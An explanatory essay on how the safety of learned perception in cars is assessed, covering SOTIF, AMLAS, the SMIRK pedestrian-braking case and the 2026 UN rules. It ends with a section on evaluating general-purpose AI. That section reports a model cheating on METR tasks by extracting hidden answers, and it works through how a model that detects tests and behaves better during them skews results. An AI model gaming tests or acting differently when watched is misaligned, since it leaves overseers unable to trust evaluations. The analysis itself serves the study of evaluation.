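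The problem went beyond the 2010 edition's wording. Ladkin writes that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not work for software whose internal workings engineers cannot analyse, and that statistical evaluation of safety-related software was still controversial in 2024. The rail industry also remains cautious. The group preparing an amendment to its software standard, *Railway Applications*, plans to acknowledge the potential of machine learning in areas that are not safety-critical.

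### The proposal to measure residual risk

Spanfelner and colleagues proposed requiring that the residual risk from a design's insufficiencies be small enough, rather than that the design have none. Engineers would first identify everything that could make the sensor misread a scene. They would then test combinations of these factors, measure the false positives, estimate how often these errors would lead the whole system to violate a safety goal, and compare that estimate with an accepted rate.

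The radar that mistakes a drink can for a car illustrates the calculation. Suppose a car meets a can in its lane once every 1,000 km, the radar classifies one such can in 100 as a vehicle, and the distance and speed trigger the brake in one in 100 of those cases:

*1/1,000 km × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 wrongful braking per 10 million km*

If the accepted rate were one per 75 million km, as Weitzel and colleagues estimated, the rate from cans alone would be 7.5 times too high. The engineers could also run the complete system on a large set of recordings and count its errors directly. In either case, the later stages must receive the real output of the earlier ones, including its errors, because they will never receive perfect data in a car.

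The manufacturer or supplier responsible for the system would choose the tests and be accountable for them. An outside assessor would examine the testing process, because Spanfelner and colleagues thought it neither possible nor reasonable to evaluate an algorithm in general. Each sensor technology could have a standard set of tests, which developers would expand for their own products. After release, the manufacturer would monitor violations on the road and compare them with the estimate.

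This would have combined the separate results into one judgement, but it left two difficult steps open. Spanfelner and colleagues left each responsible firm to define the accepted rate at first, and hoped that carmakers and suppliers would later agree on a common value, as they had for hardware failures. They also allowed engineers to neglect sufficiently rare combinations of factors. But 10,000 combinations that each account for a millionth of all driving add up to 1 percent of it, so engineers would have to limit the combined share they leave out.

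The proposal for outside assessment also came from a paper whose lead author worked for TÜV SÜD, a company that could expect to sell such assessments. That interest doesn't make the idea wrong. Spanfelner and colleagues presented their requirements as a basis for discussion.

### What engineers said at the time

Van Eikema Hommes also collected comments from industry. Companies considered ISO 26262 necessary, and many had at least tried it in pilot projects. General Motors had used it for the Volt's battery. But engineers complained about the amount of documentation and were not convinced that the software methods could guarantee safety. The standard's "proven in use" argument lets a manufacturer rely on a component's record in service, but engineers saw little use in it because collecting enough data took too long, a difficulty test drivers also faced.

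These comments are useful partly because engineers made them before they knew how the technology would develop. However, Van Eikema Hommes did not report who made each comment or how many agreed with it, and the comments are about automotive software in general.

Much of the public evidence on learned perception from this period comes from Daimler, Bosch, Volvo, TÜV SÜD and German universities. Firms that published less, possibly including Google, may have had better methods, so publications are not a reliable guide to how carefully each firm worked. But even a thorough internal procedure would not have been a common method, because competitors, suppliers and courts could not have relied on a procedure they had never seen.

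## The standards written since, and what each one supplies

In 2012, an engineer with a trained pedestrian detector could use ISO 26262 for the parts that might break, but had no standard for the scenes the detector might misread. Standards bodies and researchers have since written several documents on this second problem. These call for developers to limit how often the detector may fail and to show that the test pictures represent the roads on which it will work, though they still do not define a pedestrian in pixels.

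Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) took one detector through most of this process in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, and published the code, the images and the complete safety case. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians on country roads, and it exists only in a driving simulator. A simulated radar detects objects ahead. If the car would reach one within four seconds, a neural network uses the latest camera image to determine whether the object is a pedestrian. A second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few written rules reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The car brakes with full force if the first network detects a pedestrian and the result passes both checks.

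### Hazards that need no fault

ISO 21448 covers the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF). ISO issued a preliminary version in 2019 and the full standard in 2022. The standard deals with harm from functional insufficiencies and from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It excludes deliberate attacks, so a sticker designed to fool the camera is a matter for security standards.

The standard uses the term *triggering condition* for a circumstance that turns an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. For the radar that brakes for a drink can, the insufficiency is that the radar cannot measure height, and the triggering condition is a can lying in the lane. The scenario is just as dangerous while it is unknown, but it becomes a *known hazardous scenario* once engineers know about such cans.

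Borg and colleagues describe the process as a loop. Engineers specify the function and ask what harm it could do when it works as designed. If they cannot accept a risk, they look for its triggering conditions and change the function. They then verify that the system handles the known hazardous scenarios, and validate it by searching for unknown ones, adding any they find to the known scenarios. The loop ends when the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum rate of needless braking.

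For SMIRK, engineers from all the partner organisations held a hazard workshop and found two hazards, both of which can occur when no part is broken. The first is a missed pedestrian, which they rated as very severe but highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. The second is "ghost braking" for something that is not a pedestrian, which they rated as high in severity and very low in controllability, because they assumed the driver could do nothing about it. Engineers could already reason this way in 2012, and Spanfelner and colleagues proposed something close to it, but no standard required it.

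Spanfelner and colleagues had wanted ISO 26262 to cover functional insufficiencies. The second edition, published in 2018, left them out, and a preliminary version of ISO 21448 followed shortly afterwards as a separate document. A likely reason is that malfunctions and insufficiencies need different methods. A malfunction is a departure from a specification, so engineers can look for it by comparing the system's behaviour with the specification. An insufficiency may lie in the specification itself, or in a task that has none, so engineers have to look for driving scenes that expose it. The drawback is that a team must now follow one procedure if a faulty chip causes a needless stop and another if a misread shadow causes it.

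ISO 21448 prescribes the search and the reasoning but leaves the acceptance criterion to the developer, who also has to estimate how often the car will meet scenarios that nobody has thought of. There is a simple statistical method for this, the Good–Turing estimate. If engineers have recorded *N* needless brakings, and *f₁* of them have a cause that occurred only once, the share of future needless brakings that will come from causes not yet on the list is about

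*f₁ / N*

If a test records 40 needless brakings, and ten of them have a cause seen only once, about a quarter of future needless brakings will have new causes. This estimate holds only for roads and weather like those of the test, and a team that wants a very low rate of unknown events must still drive the test distances calculated earlier.

### Guidewords for a car's view of the world

To find triggering conditions, engineers first need to think of the ways perception can go wrong. In *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, Molloy and McDermid (2022) adapted the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from chemical engineering, for this purpose. In a HAZOP, a team applies guidewords such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to each flow in a plant and asks, for example, what happens if more liquid arrives than intended or if it flows backwards.

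Molloy and McDermid, of the University of York, apply the guidewords to the information that perception passes to the software that decides what the car does. That software has no other source to check the information against. The two kept most of the original guidewords but gave them new meanings. "As well as" means reporting something that is not there, and "other than" means a wrong classification, such as taking the moon for an amber traffic light. They also added "intermittent", for an object that appears in some images but not others, or whose class keeps changing.

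The crash in Tempe shows why Molloy and McDermid added the guideword "intermittent". Uber's software discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. A team that had applied "intermittent" to an object's class would have had to ask what the rest of the software does when the class changes. It could then have required the tracker to keep an object's path even when its class changes. The last seconds before the impact also illustrate the guideword "late", whichever account of them is correct. Molloy and McDermid write that the software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 1.2 seconds before the impact. According to the accident investigators, it never identified her as a pedestrian, and it did not detect that she was in the car's way until that moment.

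For each deviation, the team records the hazard, the road situation, the consequences, the possible causes and any safety requirement that follows. Not every deviation is dangerous. For example, a Tesla's display once showed a cloud formation as a crossing lorry, but the false lorry would have disappeared as the car drove on. Under this method, the team must decide for itself which deviations matter, so it has to know how the rest of the car will react.

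Molloy and McDermid answer the objection that competent designers would find these problems anyway by pointing out that the malfunctions they collected came from cars already on the road. Another objection is that the method takes too much work. Their partial analysis of a lane-centring function has six parameters and three types of road, so ten guidewords would give up to 180 entries for one function with one sensor. They suggest that the industry could share the analysis of common functions, as aircraft makers do with lists of known hazards, and extend it for each new design. They did not examine failures that affect several sensors at once, which they call an important area for further study. They were also still looking for ways to validate the method, and had begun to try it on a small delivery robot.

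### From a safety requirement to a trained network

In 2021 the York group also published a method for the trained component itself, *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS). It divides the work into six stages and lists 34 documents and other items that a team must use or produce. Each stage ends with a written argument that supports one part of the safety case. The table shows how the SMIRK team carried out each stage.

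| AMLAS stage | What the team must supply | What the SMIRK team chose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The safety requirements that the trained component has to meet | It must prevent both missed pedestrians and ghost braking |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements, and a check that they are the right ones | Limits on misses, false positives, position errors and processing time |
| 3. Data | Requirements for the pictures, and separate sets for development, internal tests and verification | Eight simulated people and five geometric shapes |
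| 4. Training | A record of the design choices, and internal test results | A standard detector, YOLOv5s, with about 7.5 million parameters |
| 5. Verification | Tests on pictures that had no influence on the training | Tests by engineers from a company that had not developed the model |
| 6. Deployment | Tests of the whole system in its operating conditions, and a log of its errors | 38 simulated scenarios, each repeated with random variations |

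Developers used to be unable to trace requirements from the safety goal down to a trained classifier. SMIRK's goal is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues derived two requirements for the component from this goal. It must identify pedestrians whenever the radar reports an object less than four seconds away, and it must reject false positives that do not resemble the training data. They then set numerical limits, such as missing no more than 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres. A tester can check such a limit, which was not possible with a requirement to "send correct data".

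The team also wrote about twenty requirements for the pictures, grouped by whether the data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. The pictures have to show pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres, from every angle and at any speed up to 15 km/h. A label may be at most 10 percent larger than the smallest box that contains the whole person. The SMIRK team could state in advance what the data had to contain and then check it, whereas users of the Caltech data set had to accept whichever pedestrians had been filmed in Los Angeles. Reviewers from the partner organisations inspected both sets of requirements line by line.

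To meet the requirements, the team simulated 4,928 scenes in which a person walks or runs across or along the road, and 100 in which a cone, cube or other shape crosses it. They chose proportions of men, women and children similar to those among pedestrians killed in Sweden, but included more women to reduce a possible bias. The network was trained on three adults in ordinary or business clothes. The engineers who verified it used a woman in a business suit, a child and a construction worker, none of whom appeared in the training data. This is a much stricter test than randomly dividing pictures of the same people between training and verification.

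AMLAS leaves numerical performance targets to the developer. The SMIRK team required the component to identify 93 percent of pedestrians within 80 metres. It took this figure from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance, not from a tolerable number of accidents, and confirmed by experiment that SMIRK could reach it. Spanfelner and colleagues had asked for a definition of an "adequate" model, and AMLAS requires the developer to write one down and justify it.

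### What the tests of SMIRK found

The detector alone produced too many false positives. SMIRK therefore needs its second network, the anomaly detector. This network compresses the part of the picture that contains the supposed pedestrian and then tries to reconstruct it. Because it has practised only on the training pictures, it reconstructs unfamiliar ones badly. If *x* stands for the *n* original values and *x′* for the reconstructed ones, SMIRK rejects the object when

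*[(x₁ − x′₁)² + … + (xₙ − x′ₙ)²] / n > 0.004*

The table gives the results on the verification pictures.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

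With the anomaly detector, SMIRK stayed within all four limits. It also located pedestrians to within 13 cm, against a limit of 50 cm. Borg and colleagues concluded that the component met all its requirements. An outsider can check this conclusion from their published figures, and two points need a closer look.

The requirement in the last row of the table originally allowed at most 1 percent of runs to contain more than one miss, but the test results use a limit of 3 percent. The measured rate of 2.3 percent meets the 3 percent limit but not the original one. The main text of the paper does not explain the change.

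The other is the anomaly detector's effect on pedestrian detection. Within 80 metres, it reduced false positives from 330 to 23 but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. Nearly all the additional misses were of one figure, the construction worker. Over all distances, SMIRK missed him in 3.8 percent of his pictures, compared with 0.13 percent for the woman. The woman and the child account for at most 336 of the 2,927 misses within 50 metres, leaving about 2,600 for the worker. All three figures walked the same routes, so each appears in roughly 29,000 pictures at that range. SMIRK therefore missed the worker in about 9 percent of his pictures within 50 metres, more than the 7 percent that the requirement allows on average.

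Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children, whom they considered the most difficult group, and SMIRK met those limits. The training pictures contained no work clothes, so the anomaly detector may have treated the worker as an unfamiliar object, as the team designed it to do with cones and cubes. Its errors can persist because SMIRK keeps rejecting an object it has rejected once.

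This weakness did not appear in the tests of the complete system. The team had listed 2,430 combinations of starting point, distance, appearance, speeds and direction, and selected 25 that together cover every pair of values. SMIRK began to brake at the first possible moment in all 25, including the four with the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards the car, which hit her at almost its full speed of 58 km/h. Both collisions still counted as passes because the test required only that SMIRK start to brake. SMIRK also never braked for a geometric shape.

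The evidence is narrower than the number of pictures suggests. The verification set has more than 200,000 pictures, but they show only three different people, all under the same clear sky. Borg and colleagues acknowledge such limits. The simulated scenes contain only what the team added, and hardly anything in them varies apart from the clouds. A real detector has to ignore letter boxes, shadows and advertising posters, whereas SMIRK only had to ignore an empty landscape and a few shapes. All the simulated pedestrians return the same radar signal. The operating conditions are limited to daylight, speeds of up to 70 km/h, at most one pedestrian and no other traffic, and they exclude anyone sitting or lying on the road. The team warns against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

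They believe their requirements would carry over to a real car, but that the work on data and deployment would change most. That seems reasonable for the form of the requirements, but less so for the percentages. The project also shows why public examples are so rare. The industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, and the project had to remove most traces of who contributed what.

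### The safety case for a whole vehicle

SMIRK's safety case covers one component of a system that assists a driver. UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case for the whole vehicle and lists many topics the case has to address, from sensors to maintenance. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) credits the standard with naming specific problems of neural networks, such as their vulnerability to adversarial examples, and with requiring a rigorous justification of every safety claim. UL 4600 does not set a miss rate for pedestrians or a number of test kilometres, so the manufacturer has to choose these figures and defend them.

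Much of SMIRK's safety case depends on having a driver, including its rating of a missed pedestrian as highly controllable. The driver is also expected to know that SMIRK works only by day and in clear weather, whereas a driverless car would have to detect nightfall itself. An early version of SMIRK's anomaly detector examined the whole image and showed promise at detecting darkness and heavy fog. But it could not tell the geometric shapes from people, because the objects took up too little of the image, so the team switched to examining only the area around the detected object. A driverless car would probably need to check both that area and the whole image.

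A standard of this kind suits a technology that changes quickly, because a manufacturer can use a new type of evidence without waiting for the next edition. Its weakness is that people who must argue that their own product is safe have a motive to look for favourable evidence, and a long document can make gaps hard to see. The construction worker, for example, is easy to overlook among the 34 items of SMIRK's safety case. An outsider can find him only because the team published its counts, which manufacturers seldom do.

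### ISO/PAS 8800 and the origin of the numbers

In December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 works alongside ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* states that neither of those two standards explicitly mentions deep neural networks, and describes ISO/PAS 8800 as the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning.

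A team first decides which parts of its system remain under ISO 26262. For SMIRK, the radar calculations and the brake command would stay there, and the two networks would come under ISO/PAS 8800. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes a similar division for a network that estimates a battery's charge. That project needed only these two documents because it had no complex sensors, whereas a pedestrian detector also needs ISO 21448.

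The team then derives safety requirements for the trained part. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the recommended sources for these requirements, including the safety requirements passed down from the vehicle, a definition of the possible inputs, and insufficiencies found while the system is in use. The last source makes the process a cycle, because if cars in service overlook people in work clothes, the developers have to turn that into a requirement and new data. An engineer in 2012 could have added pictures of such people and retrained the detector, but no automotive standard described how that step fits into the safety work. For known weaknesses, ISO/PAS 8800 recommends measures such as redundancy, robustness tests and artificially varied training pictures.

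*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the starting point of ISO/PAS 8800, which assumes that somebody has already divided the whole vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for its components, following ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The paper argues that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves but can ask a person to take over. It proposes its own statistical framework, and the case for that framework depends on this gap, but SMIRK's borrowed 93 percent suggests that the gap is real.

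A rough calculation shows what the missing step involves. The rate of ghost braking is

*(other objects on a collision course per km) × (share mistaken for a pedestrian)*

Suppose the radar reports such an object once every 100 km and the component mistakes one in 1,000 for a pedestrian. The car then brakes unnecessarily once every 100,000 km, which is 750 times the rate of one in 75 million km implied by Weitzel and colleagues' estimate. SMIRK's limit of 0.1 percent false positives per image measures something different from the one in 1,000 in this example, because 97 percent of the verification images contain a pedestrian. To set a meaningful limit, the team would need to know how often real radars report other objects on country roads, which cannot be measured in a simulator.

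### The United Nations rules of 2026

All these documents are voluntary unless a law or a contract refers to them. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a body of the UN Economic Commission for Europe, adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules come in two sets because countries approve cars differently. A UN Regulation serves countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, and a Global Technical Regulation also serves countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars. SMIRK would fall under neither because it only assists a driver.

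GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the Global Technical Regulation. A manufacturer must have a safety management system, meaning documented procedures for finding and controlling risks. It must also test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, write a safety case for the entire driving task, and monitor the vehicles after release. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that auditors examine the management system, simulations must meet credibility criteria, and each car must record safety-relevant data. In June, UN News expected the rules to enter into force within about a month.

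The EU's earlier rules for lorry emergency brakes prescribed particular tests at fixed speeds. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in March 2026 that the new rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, also notes that the draft did not prescribe a single performance figure. A manufacturer therefore has to propose how good pedestrian detection must be for the vehicle's operating conditions, and show that its own system is that good.

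The rules set a general level of safety. According to UN News, an automated vehicle must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 sets a similar standard, based on "careful and competent" drivers. A competent driver is a higher standard than an average one and harder to measure, because accident statistics do not show how many kilometres competent people drive. The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles is more specific, giving an indicative value of one death in ten million hours of operation. That figure applies to the whole vehicle, so a manufacturer still has to work out how many of those deaths its pedestrian detector may cause.

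In *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick welcomes the rules' neutrality between technologies and uses. He expects them to prevent the fragmented approaches that have made extra work for developers. A fixed test for camera-based detectors would indeed have been of little use for a car with laser scanners, and developers could have trained their networks to pass it. Stefano Ammirati, advocacy director of the motoring federation FIA, is more cautious. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, he calls the rules the beginning of a framework that will keep evolving, and says they are not a definitive validation of the technology.

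Much will depend on the people who assess the safety cases. An assessor of SMIRK's safety case would have to notice that a limit had changed from 1 to 3 percent and ask for the results on each figure separately. Two authorities could also reach different verdicts on the same evidence. The UN working party is preparing a guidance document to make their interpretations more alike. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft explains, among other things, how to judge a simulation's credibility and what a safety case must contain, but adds no new obligations. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the working party was still discussing a revised version in September 2026.

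## End-to-end driving and general-purpose models

The trained pedestrian detectors of the early 2010s had no full specification, and engineers learned little from inspecting their weights. Tests contained too few rare events, and a safeguard such as a second sensor could fail for the same reason as the first. But in the cars that used these detectors, the learned part did one narrow job, and hand-written rules did most of the rest. In an end-to-end driving system, the learned part covers everything from the camera to the planned path, and a general-purpose AI model has no fixed job.

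### What disappears with the object list

An end-to-end system is a single network, or a chain of networks trained together, that turns sensor data into a driving path or into steering and braking commands. Developers often train it by imitation, adjusting its parameters until the path it plans from a recorded drive resembles the one the human driver took.

If a system outputs only a path, testers can't count the pedestrians it misses. Suppose a child is standing beside a red traffic light. The network will output the same path, stopping at the light, whether or not it has detected the child, so the path won't reveal a miss that a detector test would have exposed.

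Accident investigators also lose evidence when a network produces no object list. After the crash in Tempe, they could reconstruct second by second how Uber's software had classified Elaine Herzberg. With such a network, they would have had the camera images, the planned path and millions of internal signals linking the two.

End-to-end driving removes the written planning rules along with the list, although those rules were among the few parts that engineers could prove correct. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues) summarises a seminar of safety engineers and researchers held in April 2024. The participants knew of successful experiments in formally verifying decision-making and path planning, but thought it unlikely that anyone could do the same for neural networks.

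Some end-to-end systems still output an object list as well as a path. The network that Liao and colleagues trained in 2026 both detects objects and plans a path, so testers can score its detections as before. The score is evidence about the path only to the extent that the path depends on the list, and the planning part of such a network may use internal signals that are not in the list. In Liao and colleagues' experiment, planned collisions became rarer while the general detection score fell slightly.

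Scoring the path also has an argument in its favour. Troubitsyna and colleagues call a safety metric for a learned component a contradiction, because safety is a property of the whole system. A team with a separate detector has to work out how many missed detections the rest of the car can tolerate, and hardly anyone knows how to do that. A team with an end-to-end system can skip this step, but it then depends almost entirely on evidence about the whole vehicle, which takes billions of kilometres to collect.

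### Scoring a planned path

The cheapest test replays a recording and measures how far the planned path lies from the one the human drove. If *p* is the planned position and *h* the human's position at each of *T* moments, the score is the average distance

*(|p₁ − h₁| + |p₂ − h₂| + … + |p_T − h_T|) / T*

If the human driver passed a cyclist with one metre to spare, a path 1.2 metres closer would hit the cyclist and one 1.2 metres farther away would be harmless, but both would get the same score because they are equally far from the human's path. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* that 73.9 percent of a widely used data set consisted of driving straight ahead. A simple network given the car's own motion but no camera images scored about as well as leading systems that used them, so a good score on this test does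 not show that a system perceives the road.

*NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) scores the consequences of a path over the next four seconds instead:

*score = N × D × (5T + 5P + 2C) / 12*

*N* drops, usually to zero, if the path leads to a collision that is the car's fault, and *D* is zero if the car leaves the drivable area. *T* stands for the time margin to a collision, *P* for progress and *C* for comfort. The testers must know where everybody around the car is to calculate *N*. The object list, which used to be the system's output, is therefore now part of the test set's labels, and mistakes in those labels still matter.

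As with detectors, average scores can hide rare but serious failures. A system that scores 0.90 in 99 percent of scenes and collides in the rest, scoring 0, averages 0.891. It ranks above a more cautious system that scores 0.88 in every scene and never collides.

In a *closed-loop* test, the system drives a simulated car, so its mistakes affect the situations it faces next. *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses 220 short routes with 44 kinds of difficult situation, such as a car cutting in. UniAD, a well-known end-to-end system, averaged 0.73 metres from the reference path but completed 16 percent of the routes without a violation. TCP, an older system, averaged 1.70 metres from the path and completed 30 percent. On this evidence, distance from the reference path is a poor guide even to how systems would rank when they drive.

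Results on these routes improved quickly in 2025. *ORION* reports completing 54.6 percent of routes and *SimLingo* 67.3 percent, but the higher figure still means about 72 failures in 220 attempts. The situations are harder than ordinary driving, so these figures do not directly measure accidents per kilometre. Even a perfect result would only support a claim of fewer than one failure in 73 such situations.

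Closed-loop simulation is slow, and its images may differ from those of a real camera. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes a compromise in which software generates realistic views from positions near the recorded one before the test. The score gives most weight to the views closest to where the system would have steered. This shows whether the system can recover from a small error. The results explained 80 percent of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70 percent for the best earlier method based on recordings. Both percentages measure agreement with a simulator, and agreement with driving on real roads has not yet been shown.

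Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) addresses the shortage of rare events with 4,021 recordings, about 12 hours in total, of situations with a frequency below 0.03 percent. If that is a share of driving time, a car would have to drive for at least 40,000 hours to encounter as many. People rated alternative paths for the scenes, and a system scores well if its path is close to one they preferred. This avoids treating the human driver's choice as the only right answer. But the collection contains only events that somebody recognised as unusual, and its mix of situations deliberately differs from that of real traffic.

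### Explanations in words

ORION and SimLingo build on vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text together and can answer questions about a scene. Such a system can output a reason for its actions, for example that it is slowing down because a pedestrian may step into the road. This seems to restore some of the ability to check the system that was lost with the object list, since a reviewer can compare the stated reason with the picture.

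*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested how much vision-language models' answers about driving scenes depend on the image. Twelve models answered 20,498 questions with clear images, images degraded in various ways, or no image. They often gave plausible answers without usable visual input, apparently from general knowledge and clues in the question. A model asked about a junction, for example, can guess that there are cars nearby, so a good score on predictable questions is weak evidence of good perception.

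An explanation can also describe the scene correctly but have little to do with the path the model plans. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that writes out its causal reasoning before planning a path. In difficult cases, it planned up to 12 percent more accurately than a version that produced only a path. Further training raised the agreement between its reasoning and its actions by 37 percent, which implies that the two had often disagreed before. The model takes 99 milliseconds to respond, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres.

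### One set of test runs, three results

General-purpose models learn from large collections of text, pictures and code, and people use the same model to write letters, repair software or operate a computer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates such models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks in June 2026 (METR, 2026).

METR expresses its results as a *time horizon*. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, testers estimate how long a human expert needs for each task and fit a curve that relates this time to the model's chance of success. The curve has the form

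*P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)*

Here *t* is the human time, *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits a flaw in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids, for example by extracting hidden code that contains the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on how testers treat these attempts.

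| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It judged that the model was not far beyond the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI supplied.

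This is the specification gap in a new form. The program that scores each task defines success in practice, but a model can pass without doing what the task's designers wanted. With a pedestrian detector, people could at least agree on whether a picture contained a pedestrian, but here they also have to agree on whether a solution was legitimate. METR has reviewers read suspicious runs to judge this.

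Developers of driverless cars face a similar choice over which events to count. Troubitsyna and colleagues discuss companies that extrapolate from crash-free test kilometres. A single crash undermines the extrapolation, but the company may then argue that the car was not at fault or that the next software version has fixed the cause.

### Too few long tasks

METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable with this suite. METR's January notes (2026) list 228 tasks in the suite, 31 of which should take a person eight hours or more. Testers had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. A March analysis by METR (2026) suggested that correcting for uncertain task lengths could reduce leading models' 50 percent horizons by about 30 percent, but it could not rule out a reduction anywhere between zero and 60 percent.

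Repeating a task adds less information than the number of runs suggests. METR normally runs each task six times, so 31 long tasks give 186 runs. If all runs were independent and half succeeded, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points. But on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an earlier model, GPT-5, always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. If each task counts only once, the margin is about 18 points. The Caltech data set had the same weakness, since many of its boxes showed the same person.

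A 50 percent success rate is also far below what anyone would accept from a brake. METR does not report a 99 percent horizon, because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. As a rough estimate from the curve, with *h* at 11.3 hours and an assumed *β* of 1, the model would succeed at 80 percent of 2.8-hour tasks and 99 percent of seven-minute tasks.

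Before Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) tested it on only five tasks over ten business days. METR used the results, together with other evidence, to judge how much the model might speed up AI research. It did not try to assess the model's alignment, meaning whether the model acts as its developers intend.

In November 2026 METR released an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Longer tasks ease the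 shortage of tasks at the top of the scale, but open-ended ones need human graders, which makes each test run more expensive and its result more debatable.

### No boundary around the use

A carmaker can limit a system to daylight, country roads and speeds up to 70 km/h. These limits define its operational design domain, and the tests only have to represent driving within them. The car industry defines these domains unevenly, and Troubitsyna and colleagues call the lack of specification and consistency a critical issue. With a general-purpose model, users choose the tasks, and many will think of uses the developer has never tested.

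A model's performance varies greatly between uses. METR (2026) found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks, partly because of poor perception. A developer who knew only the software figure would greatly overestimate how well the model could use an ordinary office program.

Even within software research, results from daily work differ from test results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded at 35 percent of real research tasks of four to eight hours in October, up from 13 percent in March. The curve above, with a horizon of 11.3 hours, would predict a success rate of about two thirds for tasks in the middle of that range.

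Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such differences as evidence that benchmarks greatly overstate what models can do in real work. He has a point about the size of the gap, but the two scales measure task length differently. METR's human times come from people new to the task, who need longer than a company's own staff, so a six-hour task on METR's scale is probably easier than a six-hour task at OpenAI. OpenAI's figure is also its own estimate. The rate in daily work almost tripled in seven months, so any fixed correction for the gap would soon be out of date.

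Unfamiliar use can also reveal dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways that pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. ISO 21448 prescribes much the same process for cars. In both cases the process makes progress but doesn't show how many unknown scenarios remain.

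Developers of general-purpose models can set some limits on how they are used. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training a model without live internet access, then letting employees use it, then releasing it more widely, with a safety review before each step. These limits give the model something like an operational design domain, but most of them end on release.

### When the model recognises a test

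A pedestrian detector gives the same answer for the same picture whether or not anyone is testing it. A general-purpose model can notice signs of a test and behave differently. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of cases when it takes the situation for real, and never when it recognises a test. If it suspects a test in 90 percent of test runs but in only 10 percent of ordinary use, then

*observed in tests: 0.10 × 1% = 0.1%*

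*in ordinary use: 0.90 × 1% = 0.9%*

A longer test measures the 0.1 percent more precisely but does not bring the result closer to 0.9 percent. The 3/*n* bound for a failure-free test does not hold here either, because it assumes that the system behaves the same in the test and in use.

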